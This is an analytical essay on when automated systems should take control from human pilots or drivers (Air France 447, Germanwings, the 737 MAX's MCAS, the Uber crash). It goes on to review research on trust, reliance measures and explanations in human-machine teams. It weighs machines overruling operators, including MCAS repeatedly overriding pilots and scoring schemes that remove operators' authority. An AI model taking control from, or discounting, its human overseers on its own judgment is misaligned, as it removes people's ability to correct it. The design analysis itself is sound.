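A takeover that goes well can still end badly if the machine returns control to someone who isn't ready. Breaking Defense cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected while the aircraft was still flyable. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night with unreliable readings, and one of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift.

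Breaking Defense contrasts the crash with accidents of the opposite kind, in which the machine kept control and people failed to realise that they should take over. One was a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, drove into a truck.

A safe hand-back therefore needs a sign that the operator is ready, such as a deliberate movement of the controls, and a plan in case that sign doesn't come. Auto GCAS can hand back quickly because it leaves the jet climbing or flying level, which gives the pilot time to recover. The autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected because it had lost reliable data, so the pilots had to take over immediately. Designers could give pilots more time by having the machine hold attitude and engine power steady, without relying on airspeed readings, while it displays an explanation of the fault.

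### Germanwings 9525

In March 2015, a Germanwings captain left the cockpit while his Airbus A320 was cruising at 38,000 feet. The copilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He ignored calls from air traffic controllers, the captain's attempts to get back in, and the ground warning system. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps.

Lawless proposes to prevent such tragedies by authorizing machines to override dysfunctional operators. The A320 already had a map good enough to produce a terrain warning, so the aircraft could have calculated that its descent would end in a mountain and that there was no runway on the way. A system like Auto GCAS could then have pulled the aircraft up at the last safe moment, provided the copilot couldn't switch the system off.

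The autopilot could also have run a simpler check ten minutes earlier and rejected a target altitude far below the mountains ahead. This would catch typing errors too. The check alone would not have been enough, because the copilot could still have disconnected the autopilot and flown down by hand.

Pulling up would have solved only the immediate problem. The copilot would still have been at the controls, and could have tried again or shut down the engines. To save the passengers, the machine would have had to keep control and land, or let the captain back in. Either would have required it to decide who should fly the aircraft, which is much harder than detecting a mountain ahead. It would have had to distinguish a murderous copilot locking out a captain from a loyal copilot locking out a hijacker.

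The design of the cockpit door already involved a similar choice. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted strong doors that a pilot inside can keep locked even if someone outside enters the emergency code. This protects the pilots if a hijacker forces a crew member to reveal the code. On the Germanwings flight, it also allowed the copilot to keep the captain out.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

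Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can go wrong when a machine overrules people who are fit to fly. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was pointing dangerously high. Software called MCAS then adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. It could also start again a few seconds after a pilot countered it, and the Lion Air captain had to counter it more than 20 times. Pilots could disable it with a pair of switches, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, and the Lion Air crew didn't identify the problem. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. When they restored electric power,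 MCAS pushed the nose down again.

MCAS failed as a safety monitor in several ways. It relied on one sensor without checking the other, its response was dangerous if that sensor was wrong, and it kept pushing the nose down while the pilots were clearly trying to raise it. The pilots could cancel it, but this helped little because they had to diagnose the fault within minutes while alarms were sounding.

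Boeing's redesign addresses these failures. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each event, and always weakly enough for the pilots to counter it by pulling back.

The value of the comparison depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose each gives a dangerously high reading on one flight in 100,000. With one sensor, the software would wrongly push the nose down on ten flights in a million. If the failures are unrelated, both sensors will be wrong on only one flight in ten billion. However, the software will be unavailable on about 20 flights in a million, when one sensor has failed. The comparison is still worthwhile if pilots can fly safely without the software. But if ice can block both sensors at once, the risk of both being wrong may be far higher than one in ten billion.

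### The Uber crash of 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel whose job, as *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020) explains, was to intervene if necessary. She was looking at her phone. Lawless summarises the timeline that investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed from the car's data:

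| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The radar detected Herzberg |
| 5.2 seconds | The laser sensor detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 seconds | The software changed this to a stationary vehicle that the car would miss |
| 3.8 to 2.7 seconds | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 seconds | The software classified her as a stationary bicycle that the car would miss |
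| 1.5 seconds | The classification changed back to an unknown object that the car would miss |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised a bicycle and an unavoidable hazard, and suppressed any action for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver took control |
| 0.7 seconds after impact | The safety driver braked |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier movements, so it couldn't determine that Herzberg was crossing the road. It also didn't predict a path for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. According to Fortune (2019), the vision system failed to classify her partly because Uber had trained it to expect pedestrians only in crosswalks.

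The one-second suppression was meant to prevent unnecessary braking after false alarms, but it used up most of the remaining time. At 45 miles an hour, the software's maximum speed, a car covers about 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. Full braking over that distance would have cut its speed to roughly 18 miles an hour, if the brakes had responded at once. Braking over the last 0.2 seconds would have cut it only to about 42. But the software didn't brake hard even then, because it wasn't designed to when braking could no longer prevent the collision. This was a poor rule, since a slower impact is much easier to survive.

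In 2019, Lawless and colleagues judged that "the car performed appropriately" and faster than the safety driver, but that nobody had programmed it to share its information. They relied on the investigators' preliminary findings that the car detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and selected emergency braking at 1.3 seconds, though the emergency brakes weren't operational. In another paper that year, Lawless wrote that engineers had disconnected the brakes to improve the ride.

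The full timeline doesn't support the first part of that judgement. The car detected an object early but predicted until 1.2 seconds before impact that it would miss the object, so it had no collision warning to give before then. Lawless's later summary describes the lost tracking history, the missing predictions for pedestrians and the suppression as flaws that Uber has since corrected.

The complaint about sharing is stronger. For almost 20 minutes before the crash, the car's display showed nothing that the driver had to respond to, which probably encouraged her to stop paying attention. The car could also have signalled its uncertainty. Alerts for every unidentified object would soon have become a nuisance, but it is more unusual for the classification of an object ahead to keep switching between vehicle and "other". An alert 2.7 seconds before the crash would have given the driver time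 to look up, though perhaps not enough to stop.

The crash also reversed the usual roles in run-time assurance, with the complex software in charge and a bored human as the monitor and backup. The Volvo that Uber had converted came with automatic safety systems that could have served as a simple, independent monitor, but Uber had partly disabled them because their radar used the same frequency as Uber's. The most promising takeover in this case would therefore have been for the Volvo's systems to overrule Uber's software, which would not have required assessing the driver.

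### A wager on self-authorizing machines

In 2019, *AI Magazine* published a wager on whether a self-authorizing AI system would take control from a human operator. In 2022, Lawless wrote that machines that could recognize when their human teammates were complacent or malicious were "thought to be possible over the next few years".

Whether these systems are "self-authorizing" depends on how the term is defined. If it covers any machine that takes control without asking at that moment, Auto GCAS qualified by 2019 and Autoland in 2025. But in both cases people decided beforehand what would trigger the takeover, what the machine would do, and how a pilot could stop it. A stricter definition would require the machine to judge for itself that its operator was unfit and that it should therefore have authority. None of the systems above meets that definition.

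### Should the operator always be able to cancel?

The best argument for a right to cancel is that the operator may have information the machine lacks. The 737 MAX pilots could tell that their aircraft wasn't about to stall, but the software couldn't. Designers can't anticipate every broken sensor or unusual emergency, so the ability to cancel protects against errors they didn't foresee. It also protects against hackers, who could otherwise take over a machine and leave the people aboard unable to stop it. Lawless cites a newspaper editorial warning that adversaries could hack and seize control of AI systems.

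The best argument against letting operators cancel a takeover is that some of those who most need overruling will cancel it. The Germanwings copilot would have done so, and a drunk driver who feels fine probably would too. Even a well-meaning pilot who is disoriented can feel certain that the jet is level while it is diving, and may cancel a correct recovery after mistaking it for a malfunction.

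The risk of letting the operator cancel a takeover therefore depends on why the operator is unfit. There is almost no risk if the pilot is unconscious, because an unconscious pilot can't cancel. The risk is greater if the operator is disoriented or drunk, and if the operator is malicious, the right to cancel defeats the purpose of the takeover.

As a rough comparison for airliners, suppose that one flight in 100 million has a malicious pilot, that a takeover nobody can cancel would stop every attack, and that the system wrongly seizes control and crashes once per billion flight hours. With two-hour flights, that is 0.2 crashes per 100 million flights, so the system would prevent five times as many crashes as it caused. If it failed ten times as often, it would cause two crashes for each one it prevented. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in its first two years of service, so regulators would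 have good reason to doubt a manufacturer's claim that its system would cause only one crash per billion flight hours.

The right to cancel is thus a sensible default, but it can have exceptions. An exception is easiest to defend when hardly anyone has a good reason to give the dangerous command, several independent sensors confirm the danger, and the machine has a safe state to fall back on. A train that passes a red signal usually meets these conditions. An airliner heading for a mountain may meet the first two but not the third, because someone or something still has to land it.

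Designers could also make cancelling harder without ruling it out. An airliner could require both pilots to agree to override a terrain escape. Under that rule, the Germanwings copilot could not have overridden it alone. But if one pilot fainted and the system then acted on a faulty sensor, the other pilot could not stop it.

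## Trust between operator and machine

Whether a pilot leaves a safety system on or a driver cancels an automatic emergency stop depends partly on how much they trust the machine. Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, but the answers are poor predictors of what people will do.

### Trusting and relying

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) cites Lee and See's common 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a recommendation. Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves trust. A person's trust is calibrated if it matches the machine's trustworthiness. Someone who trusts a machine more than it deserves overtrusts it.

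A person can rely on an adviser without trusting them. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. The customer may know that the adviser earns a commission on every fund, but still buy the recommended fund because it is better than leaving the money in cash. Another customer may trust an adviser in general but reject one recommendation because it is based on a mistake about their taxes.

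*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system's advice and how often they followed it. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for only about 18 percent of the variance in how often they followed it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

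### The objection to "trustworthy" machines

Some researchers think trust is the wrong word for machines. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) argues that people judge each other's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust that rests mainly on benevolence or integrity suffers little from poor performance alone. Neither quality applies to a machine, so only ability remains, which for a machine amounts to reliability. A machine also has nothing to lose if the team fails.

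The paper criticises experiments that neglect what trust means. In one, people reported more trust in a robot they controlled, although trust usually means accepting vulnerability whether or not one has control. The paper recommends calibrating reliance instead, by comparing how reliable people think a machine is with how reliable it has proved to be.

Researchers who still apply the word "trust" to machines generally use it in a narrower sense. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, treats trust in a machine as a person's perception of its trustworthiness. Lee and See's definition requires only the person to be vulnerable, as a pilot is when a software failure could be fatal.

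Trust also covers benevolence and integrity, which a record of past performance leaves out. The 2023 paper accepts that machines can inherit these qualities from their designers. When pilots learned that Boeing had left MCAS out of the 737 MAX flight manual, they had a reason to trust the aircraft less, even if its sensors had never failed on their own flights.

The objection is largely right about measurement, though. Verhagen's trust questionnaire has eight items, including reliability, safety and likeability. A fall in the average score does not show whether people think the machine is less reliable or merely like it less.

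### Following right advice and resisting wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues measure behaviour directly. They ask people for an answer, show them the machine's advice, and then ask for a final answer. This gives two shares:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / cases where the person starts wrong and the advice is right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / cases where the person starts right and the advice is wrong

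In the earlier example, a machine is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person in 70. Both are right in 56 cases, and they disagree in 38, where the machine is right in 24 and the person in 14. Suppose four operators each have this same record before they see the machine's advice, and none changes an answer that matches the machine's.

| Operator | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Final agreement with machine | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers |
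|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 18 of 24 | 2 of 14 | 82% | 75% | 86% | 86 |
| Indiscriminate | 12 of 24 | 8 of 14 | 82% | 50% | 43% | 74 |
| Always follows | 24 of 24 | 14 of 14 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Never follows | 0 of 24 | 0 of 14 | 62% | 0% | 100% | 70 |

The discerning and indiscriminate operators have the same agreement rate and the same switch rate (20 of the 38 disagreements), but the discerning operator gets 12 more answers right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both rates alongside the two shares, which do differ between the operators.

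Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be read together, because an operator who always follows the advice maximises the first and one who never follows it maximises the second. The two can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. Adding the two shares gives a quick check. Someone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong always totals 100 percent, and a higher total indicates that they can tell good advice from bad. The discerning operator's total is 161 percent and the indiscriminate operator's is 93 percent.

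This check changes the reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Among people who saw no explanations, relative AI reliance was 30 percent and relative self-reliance was 72 percent. These people therefore switched to wrong advice in 28 percent of cases, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds at all, whereas the researchers took the 72 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

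The same experiment shows that a trust score can fail to reflect how people use advice. People who also saw explanations switched to right advice more often than the other group, in 39 percent of cases, but average trust ratings were nearly the same, at 4.40 out of 7 with explanations and 4.45 without.

Researchers have not agreed on one measure. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the two shares, ten used an older method that compares only the advice with the final answer, and two used a scheme that classifies all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. In the example, the older method counts the six cases in which person and machine are both wrong as over-reliance, although the advice misled nobody.

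Measuring the two shares requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which operators rarely do in practice. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were laypeople, who may handle advice differently from trained pilots or doctors.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

A person may follow a machine too often, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these problems. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the machine, and compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

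Suppose that the 38 disagreements in the example include 20 routine cases, in which the machine is right 18 times, and 18 unusual ones, in which the person is right 12 times. An ideal operator follows the machine in the routine cases and their own judgement in the unusual ones, and gets 86 of the 100 cases right. Without any way to tell the cases apart, the best policy is always to follow the machine, which gives 80. The information is therefore worth six right answers, and Guo and colleagues use this value as their unit:

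reliance loss = (ideal score − best score possible at the person's reliance level) / value of the information

discrimination loss = (best score possible at that level − actual score) / value of the information

| Operator | Reliance level | Best score at that level | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 53% | 86 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Indiscriminate | 53% | 86 | 74 | 0 | 2 |
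| Always follows | 100% | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Never follows | 0% | 70 | 70 | 2.7 | 0 |

The indiscriminate operator already follows the machine as often as the ideal operator does, so telling them to trust it more or less would not address the problem. They need help recognising the unusual cases. Operators who always follow the machine have a discrimination loss of 0 because they never choose between the two answers, so a loss of 0 does not prove skill.

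Guo and colleagues allow the scores to use any payoff, not just a count of right answers, so a fatal error can weigh more than a trivial one. Choosing the wrong adviser also has little effect on the score when both advisers were about equally likely to be right.

Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyze an earlier experiment, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the gap between their scores and the ideal score came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The ideal score is difficult to estimate when every question is different, because a calculation based on the same data can overestimate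 it. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, and reached the same conclusions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people also had trouble telling right AI advice from wrong. Those who saw no explanations overrode wrong advice in only 40 percent of cases. With explanations the figure was 37.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

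### How success and failure change trust

All these measures treat trust or reliance as fixed, but people revise their opinion of a machine as they use it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model this with two running totals:

trust = α / (α + β)

Here α represents good experiences with the machine and β bad ones, and both include the expectations a person starts with. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds one to β. The full model treats trust as a probability distribution called a Beta distribution, and the formula gives its average.

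Suppose that α is 100 and β is 50, so trust is 0.67. If successes and failures both add 20, a success raises trust to 0.71 and a failure lowers it to 0.59. The failure changes trust twice as much because the person already expected success and so learns less from a success. Most people in Guo and Yang's data also gave failures more weight. If a failure adds 50 instead, trust falls to 0.50, a drop more than four times as large as the gain from a success.

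In the long run, trust settles at

r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

where r is the machine's reliability. If the weights are equal, trust in a machine that is right 90 percent of the time settles at 0.90. With weights of 20 and 50, it settles at 0.78, so the person never comes to trust the machine as much as its success rate would warrant. That may still be sensible if failures do much more harm than successes do good.

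Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking their images for threats. The drones' threat detector was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model needs few questionnaires once it has estimated a person's weights, but it also needs data on whether the machine succeeded, which may not be available until much later.

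Drawing on research about learning, *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* argues that one failure after 999 successes can quickly destroy trust in a machine, because the person has never learned to expect failures. In Guo and Yang's model, with the weights above, the same failure would lower trust only from 0.998 to 0.995. Their experiment cannot show which prediction is right, since none of its drones was nearly that reliable.

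Verhagen tested whether the effect of a failure depends on how closely people work with the machine. The experiment, first published in 2024, had 80 people search for victims in a simulated disaster with a software agent called RescueBot. Three times, RescueBot forecast rain and advised them either to shelter or to carry on. Its second forecast was wrong, and people who followed it lost ten points. RescueBot then apologised. People rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each forecast.

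| How the pair worked | After right advice | After wrong advice | After right advice again | Correlation between trust and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each could do everything alone | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Each had separate tasks | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Joint work was optional but faster | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| All work was joint | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

Trust fell further in the two groups that could work jointly, and it did not return to its original level. In these groups it also followed the accuracy of RescueBot's advice more closely, which Verhagen interprets as better calibration. But accuracy took the same three values for everyone (100, 50 and 67 percent). The correlation shows that trust moved in the right direction, but not that it reached the right level, and a group that overreacted to the error could also have a high correlation. The groups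 did not differ measurably in how often they followed the advice.

Even well-calibrated trust can fail in a particular case. If a coding agent's last 50 requests for approval were harmless, its user has good reason to trust it in general, but that record doesn't justify approving a command that would delete the wrong files. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment, testers who had already handled many requests were less likely to refuse them. This fits a model in which trust grows with each success, although fatigue could produce the same pattern.

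### When the machine should act or ask

A machine that can estimate a person's trust can take it into account when planning. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that clears a table with a person, who can step in and move an object. The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it plans with a model of how its actions change trust and how the person behaves at each level.

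A simplified example shows how such an estimate could help a robot decide whether to ask first. Suppose a robot has a 10 percent chance of dropping a glass, that a broken glass costs 100 points, and that asking the person costs 5 points in lost time but prevents the accident. A person who trusts the robot less watches it more closely, so suppose they catch a falling glass with a probability of 1 minus their trust. The expected cost of acting without asking is then

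0.10 × trust × 100

If trust is 0.4, this comes to 4 points, and the robot should act. If trust is 0.9, it comes to 9 points, and the robot should ask. The robot therefore needs to ask more often when people trust it more, because they are less likely to notice its mistakes.

*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes that a robot should use its estimate of a teammate's trust when deciding whether to respect that trust. For a table-clearing robot that never drops plastic bottles, this could mean warning the person that its record with bottles is weak evidence of how well it handles glasses. A robot designed only to raise trust could instead start with the bottles and move on to the glasses once the person had stopped watching.

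If trust is too low, the machine can offer more support. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI system gives supporting explanations when users' trust is low, to keep them from rejecting good advice.

*TIP* (2023) extends Guo and Yang's model to larger teams, where the estimate of trust must also account for what people tell each other. In the model, an operator's trust in a robot rises when they hear that a colleague trusts it more. The increase depends on the gap between their levels of trust and on how much the operator trusts the colleague. The model assumes that colleagues report their trust truthfully.

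### Trust in the operator

Lawless (2024) argues in *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams* that trust in a team has to run in both directions. He calls this idea "a startling result" and traces it to an editorial he and his colleagues wrote for a 2017 book. He complains that discussions of AI concentrate on its effects on people and overlook the need for machines to intervene when people fail. Besides the Germanwings crash, he cites a 2023 incident in which an F-35 flew another 60 miles after its pilot ejected.

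The F-35 case supports the need for a machine that can take over, but it has little to do with trust. The jet needed a signal that the seat was empty and a safe way to come down; it did not need to assess its pilot's trustworthiness. Lawless also gives no measure of the operator's trust in the machine or the machine's trust in the operator. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish trust in automation from mutual trust, and criticise an earlier review for covering mainly people's trust in AI.

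If the objection to "trustworthy" machines is right, a machine cannot trust anyone either, because it is not vulnerable. Its "trust" in the operator can then only mean a stored estimate of how likely the operator is to do a task correctly. Guo and Yang's formula, with the roles reversed, would give an operator with eight good decisions and two bad ones a score of 0.8.

Such an estimate could show things that sensors of the operator's present state cannot, such as a slow decline in the quality of someone's decisions over several months, or that an operator is usually right to overrule the machine in fog but usually wrong at night. The machine could then ask for a second confirmation at night and leave the operator's authority intact the rest of the time.

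The risks are greater if the operator's score decides who has control. Someone must determine which decisions were good, and a machine that judges them by its own conclusions will mark down operators who correct it. If Stanislav Petrov had started with a score of 0.8 when the Soviet system issued its five false missile warnings, counting each rejected warning as an error would have lowered his score to 0.53. Judging his decisions by whether the warnings were true would have raised it to 0.87.

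A low score can also become permanent. Suppose a machine takes control away from any operator whose score falls below 0.7. An operator who starts at 0.8 and makes two mistakes in a row drops to 0.67. They then make no more decisions that could raise their score, even if they are normally right 90 percent of the time. One in a hundred operators with that accuracy would lose control after their first two decisions. Regular simulator exercises would give them a way to regain control.

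A good record does not show that an operator is fit now. An excellent pilot can faint, and a copilot who plans to crash may have flown safely for years. A decision to remove someone's authority in an emergency should therefore depend mainly on present evidence, such as a missed prompt or an aircraft heading for the ground.

Scoring could also change how people behave. Operators who know that each disagreement may reduce their authority have a reason to stop disagreeing. Their agreement rate would rise, and their relative self-reliance would fall because they would accept the machine's answer even when it was wrong and the team needed them to object.

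## Explanations within the team

An operator needs to know what a machine is doing and why in order to object at the right moment. In 2019, Lawless and colleagues argued that researchers must master interdependence mathematically to make machines' actions explainable to their teammates and to society. Whether that would work depends on what the explanation is for and how long the person has to take it in.

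### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Researchers often use transparency, explanation and interpretability interchangeably, so Verhagen proposes separate definitions. Transparency means that a machine discloses information about itself, such as its goals or its next action. An explanation clarifies that information by giving causes and connections. Interpretability is how well a person can make sense of what the machine discloses. For example, a search robot is transparent if it announces that it is going to the kitchen. If it adds that its sensors show two people trapped there, it is explaining. If it instead gives only a room code that the rescuer has never seen, it has disclosed its plan, but the rescuer can't interpret it.

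In *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021) define transparency more broadly, as how well an interface helps an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. They add that neural networks tend to perform better than other machines but communicate worse, because their knowledge is spread across statistical patterns that nobody can read directly.

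### Before, during and after

People need explanations at three different times, and the time available differs enormously.

| When | The person's question | What they need | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Should I follow this? | Evidence they can check, and how sure the machine is | Seconds to minutes |
| During a takeover | What is it doing, and why? | What triggered it, what happens next and how to cancel | A few seconds at most |
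| After an accident | What went wrong? | A record of events, and what would have happened otherwise | Weeks or months |

Suppose a delivery cart's software advises its remote operator to wait at a crossing that looks empty. The operator can use a video image marked with what the software has detected. If the cart instead brakes by itself, the operator needs a few words about the obstacle. An investigator studying a collision later needs the full sensor log and a way to test whether the cart would have stopped if the software had classified the pedestrian correctly.

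Lawless and colleagues estimated that the Uber test car could have passed on what it had detected almost five seconds before its safety driver became aware of the danger. The later, fuller timeline suggests that the car could not have given a definite collision warning until well after that point. Even with five seconds, reading a 20-word explanation at a typical speed of about four words a second would leave no time to act on it. A fighter jet that pulls itself up at the last moment allows no time for an explanation, so its pilots have to learn beforehand how the system behaves.

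### From a measure of interdependence to an explanation

In their 2019 article, Lawless and colleagues expect explainable AI to be "an affordance of computational context", but they don't set out how a mathematics of interdependence would produce explanations.

A score for the team does not explain why one of its members took a particular action. In the example of the rescuer and the drone that always search opposite sides of the street, the drone may be watching the rescuer and taking the other side, the rescuer may be giving way to the drone, or both may be following a dispatcher's plan. The joint entropy is 1 bit in all three cases, and the full table of probabilities is also the same, so neither can show why the drone went left. To find out, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by sending the rescuer to the other side without telling the dispatcher and seeing whether the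 drone switches too.

Teams can also coordinate very well without being able to explain their actions. Stowers and colleagues describe OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that beat top human players at the video game *Dota 2*. The networks worked well with each other but did worse with human partners, and researchers traced the problem to the networks' training, which had involved only other machines. That training had not taught them to tell a person what they were about to do.

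The most serious difficulty comes from the theory itself. Lawless holds that nobody can break down a good team's performance into individual contributions. The 2019 article accepts that the structure of the best teams therefore becomes "an impediment to determining how each member of a team contributes", while dysfunctional teams reveal too much information. If this is right, improving a team's interdependence would make the team harder to explain, and an investigator trying to find out whether the pilot or the software caused a crash would learn least from the best-fitted crews.

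Lawless has a good reply, because dividing up the credit for a result is different from explaining an action. He has since argued that machines should be able to describe causes and effects to their human teammates, even if only roughly. A drone could report that it has searched the left side as far as the bridge, that its battery is at 20 percent, and that it will turn back in two minutes because it needs the remaining charge for the return flight. These statements about its past, present and plans can be true and useful even if nobody can calculate the drone's share of the credit for a rescue.

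People need to ask for explanations as well as give them. In the 2019 article's version of the 1983 Soviet false alarm, Stanislav Petrov told his duty officer that the missile warning was false, and the officer passed this up the chain of command without asking why. Petrov was right, but his superiors could not tell that from the message.

The reply preserves explainability but makes little use of the mathematics. To give a causal account, the drone needs a record of what it did and a model of what would have changed its decision. Stowers and colleagues recommend causal and counterfactual models for this, and neither requires a measure of the team's entropy. Interdependence may still help designers decide what to explain, since a rescuer who has to carry every victim the robot finds needs different information from one who works alone at the other end of the building.

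### Reasons in a rescue team

Verhagen tested that idea in an online experiment during the pandemic. Each of the 72 participants worked with RescueBot, the agent from the later trust experiment, to bring eight victims to safety. In the low-interdependence task, the participant and RescueBot had separate lists of victims. In the high-interdependence task, they shared one list, and RescueBot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls.

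Eighteen people used each of the four versions of RescueBot. The silent version spoke only to ask for help. The transparent version also reported its actions and what it had found. The explaining version added reasons, for example that it was searching an area because that area was the closest one left. The adaptive version gave most reasons only once and sent fewer messages when time was short. Verhagen paused the task twice to ask participants what RescueBot was doing, where it had been and what it had found. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

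| Version | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explaining | 47% | 71% |

When the person and RescueBot worked largely apart, all three versions that communicated clearly did better than the silent one, and adding reasons to plain reports helped little. When they depended on each other, only the version that gave explanations did measurably better than the silent one. Verhagen suggests that people who need their partner already pay attention to it, so they learn little new from reports alone. However, the questions also differed between the two tasks. In the high-interdependence task, some were about which victims RescueBot could not carry or identify, and a person could answer these after learning a simple rule. Comparing versions within each column is therefore safer than comparing across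 columns.

Knowing more about RescueBot did not measurably improve the team's results, which were similar for all four versions. With 18 people per version, the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit. In the high-interdependence task, each extra percentage point of correct answers was associated with about 0.27 more points of team performance. At that rate, the explaining version's 15-point advantage over the silent one would correspond to only about four points of team performance.

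The explanations also seem to have affected how people divided the work. People who received reasons left RescueBot to rescue more of the victims they had found than people with the silent version did. This may be because rescuers no longer went to a victim once they learned that the robot was on its way. But people trusted all three versions that communicated about equally, and they felt they understood the explaining version no better than the transparent one.

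### Better decisions or more agreement?

Most other experiments concern explanations given before a person decides whether to follow an AI's advice. The results were already discouraging by 2025. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an earlier meta-analysis, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. Several experiments had also found that explanations made people accept advice more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

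Explanations written by language models are more fluent than the charts and lists in many of those studies, but they have not changed the pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right in roughly 70 percent of cases. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and found out after each one whether they were right.

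The type of explanation accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in people's accuracy, which could easily be due to chance. It accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in how often they followed the AI, a small effect, but one unlikely to be due to chance. People who saw explanations followed the AI's predictions more often, whether they were right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy largely cancelled out. Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive styles of explanation may also have slowed people down and made them worse at recognising wrong predictions.

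Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Between the last two stages, their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. Some of the rise in confidence may come from seeing the same question a third time. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so most would probably have done better by copying its answers.

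When an AI is usually right, people can become more accurate by agreeing with it more often, without getting better at judging its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications and was right in 75 percent of cases. Explanations made people follow the advice more often and improved their accuracy overall, but people became no better at overriding wrong advice. The same explanations could therefore have lowered their accuracy if the AI had been wrong more often than right.

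The experiment also tested whether people benefit from seeing how the AI reached its advice. Some participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether these assessments agreed or not. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the advice was right, yet people followed it more when they saw the assessments agree. Seeing a conflict barely changed their decisions. The paper recommends showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability.

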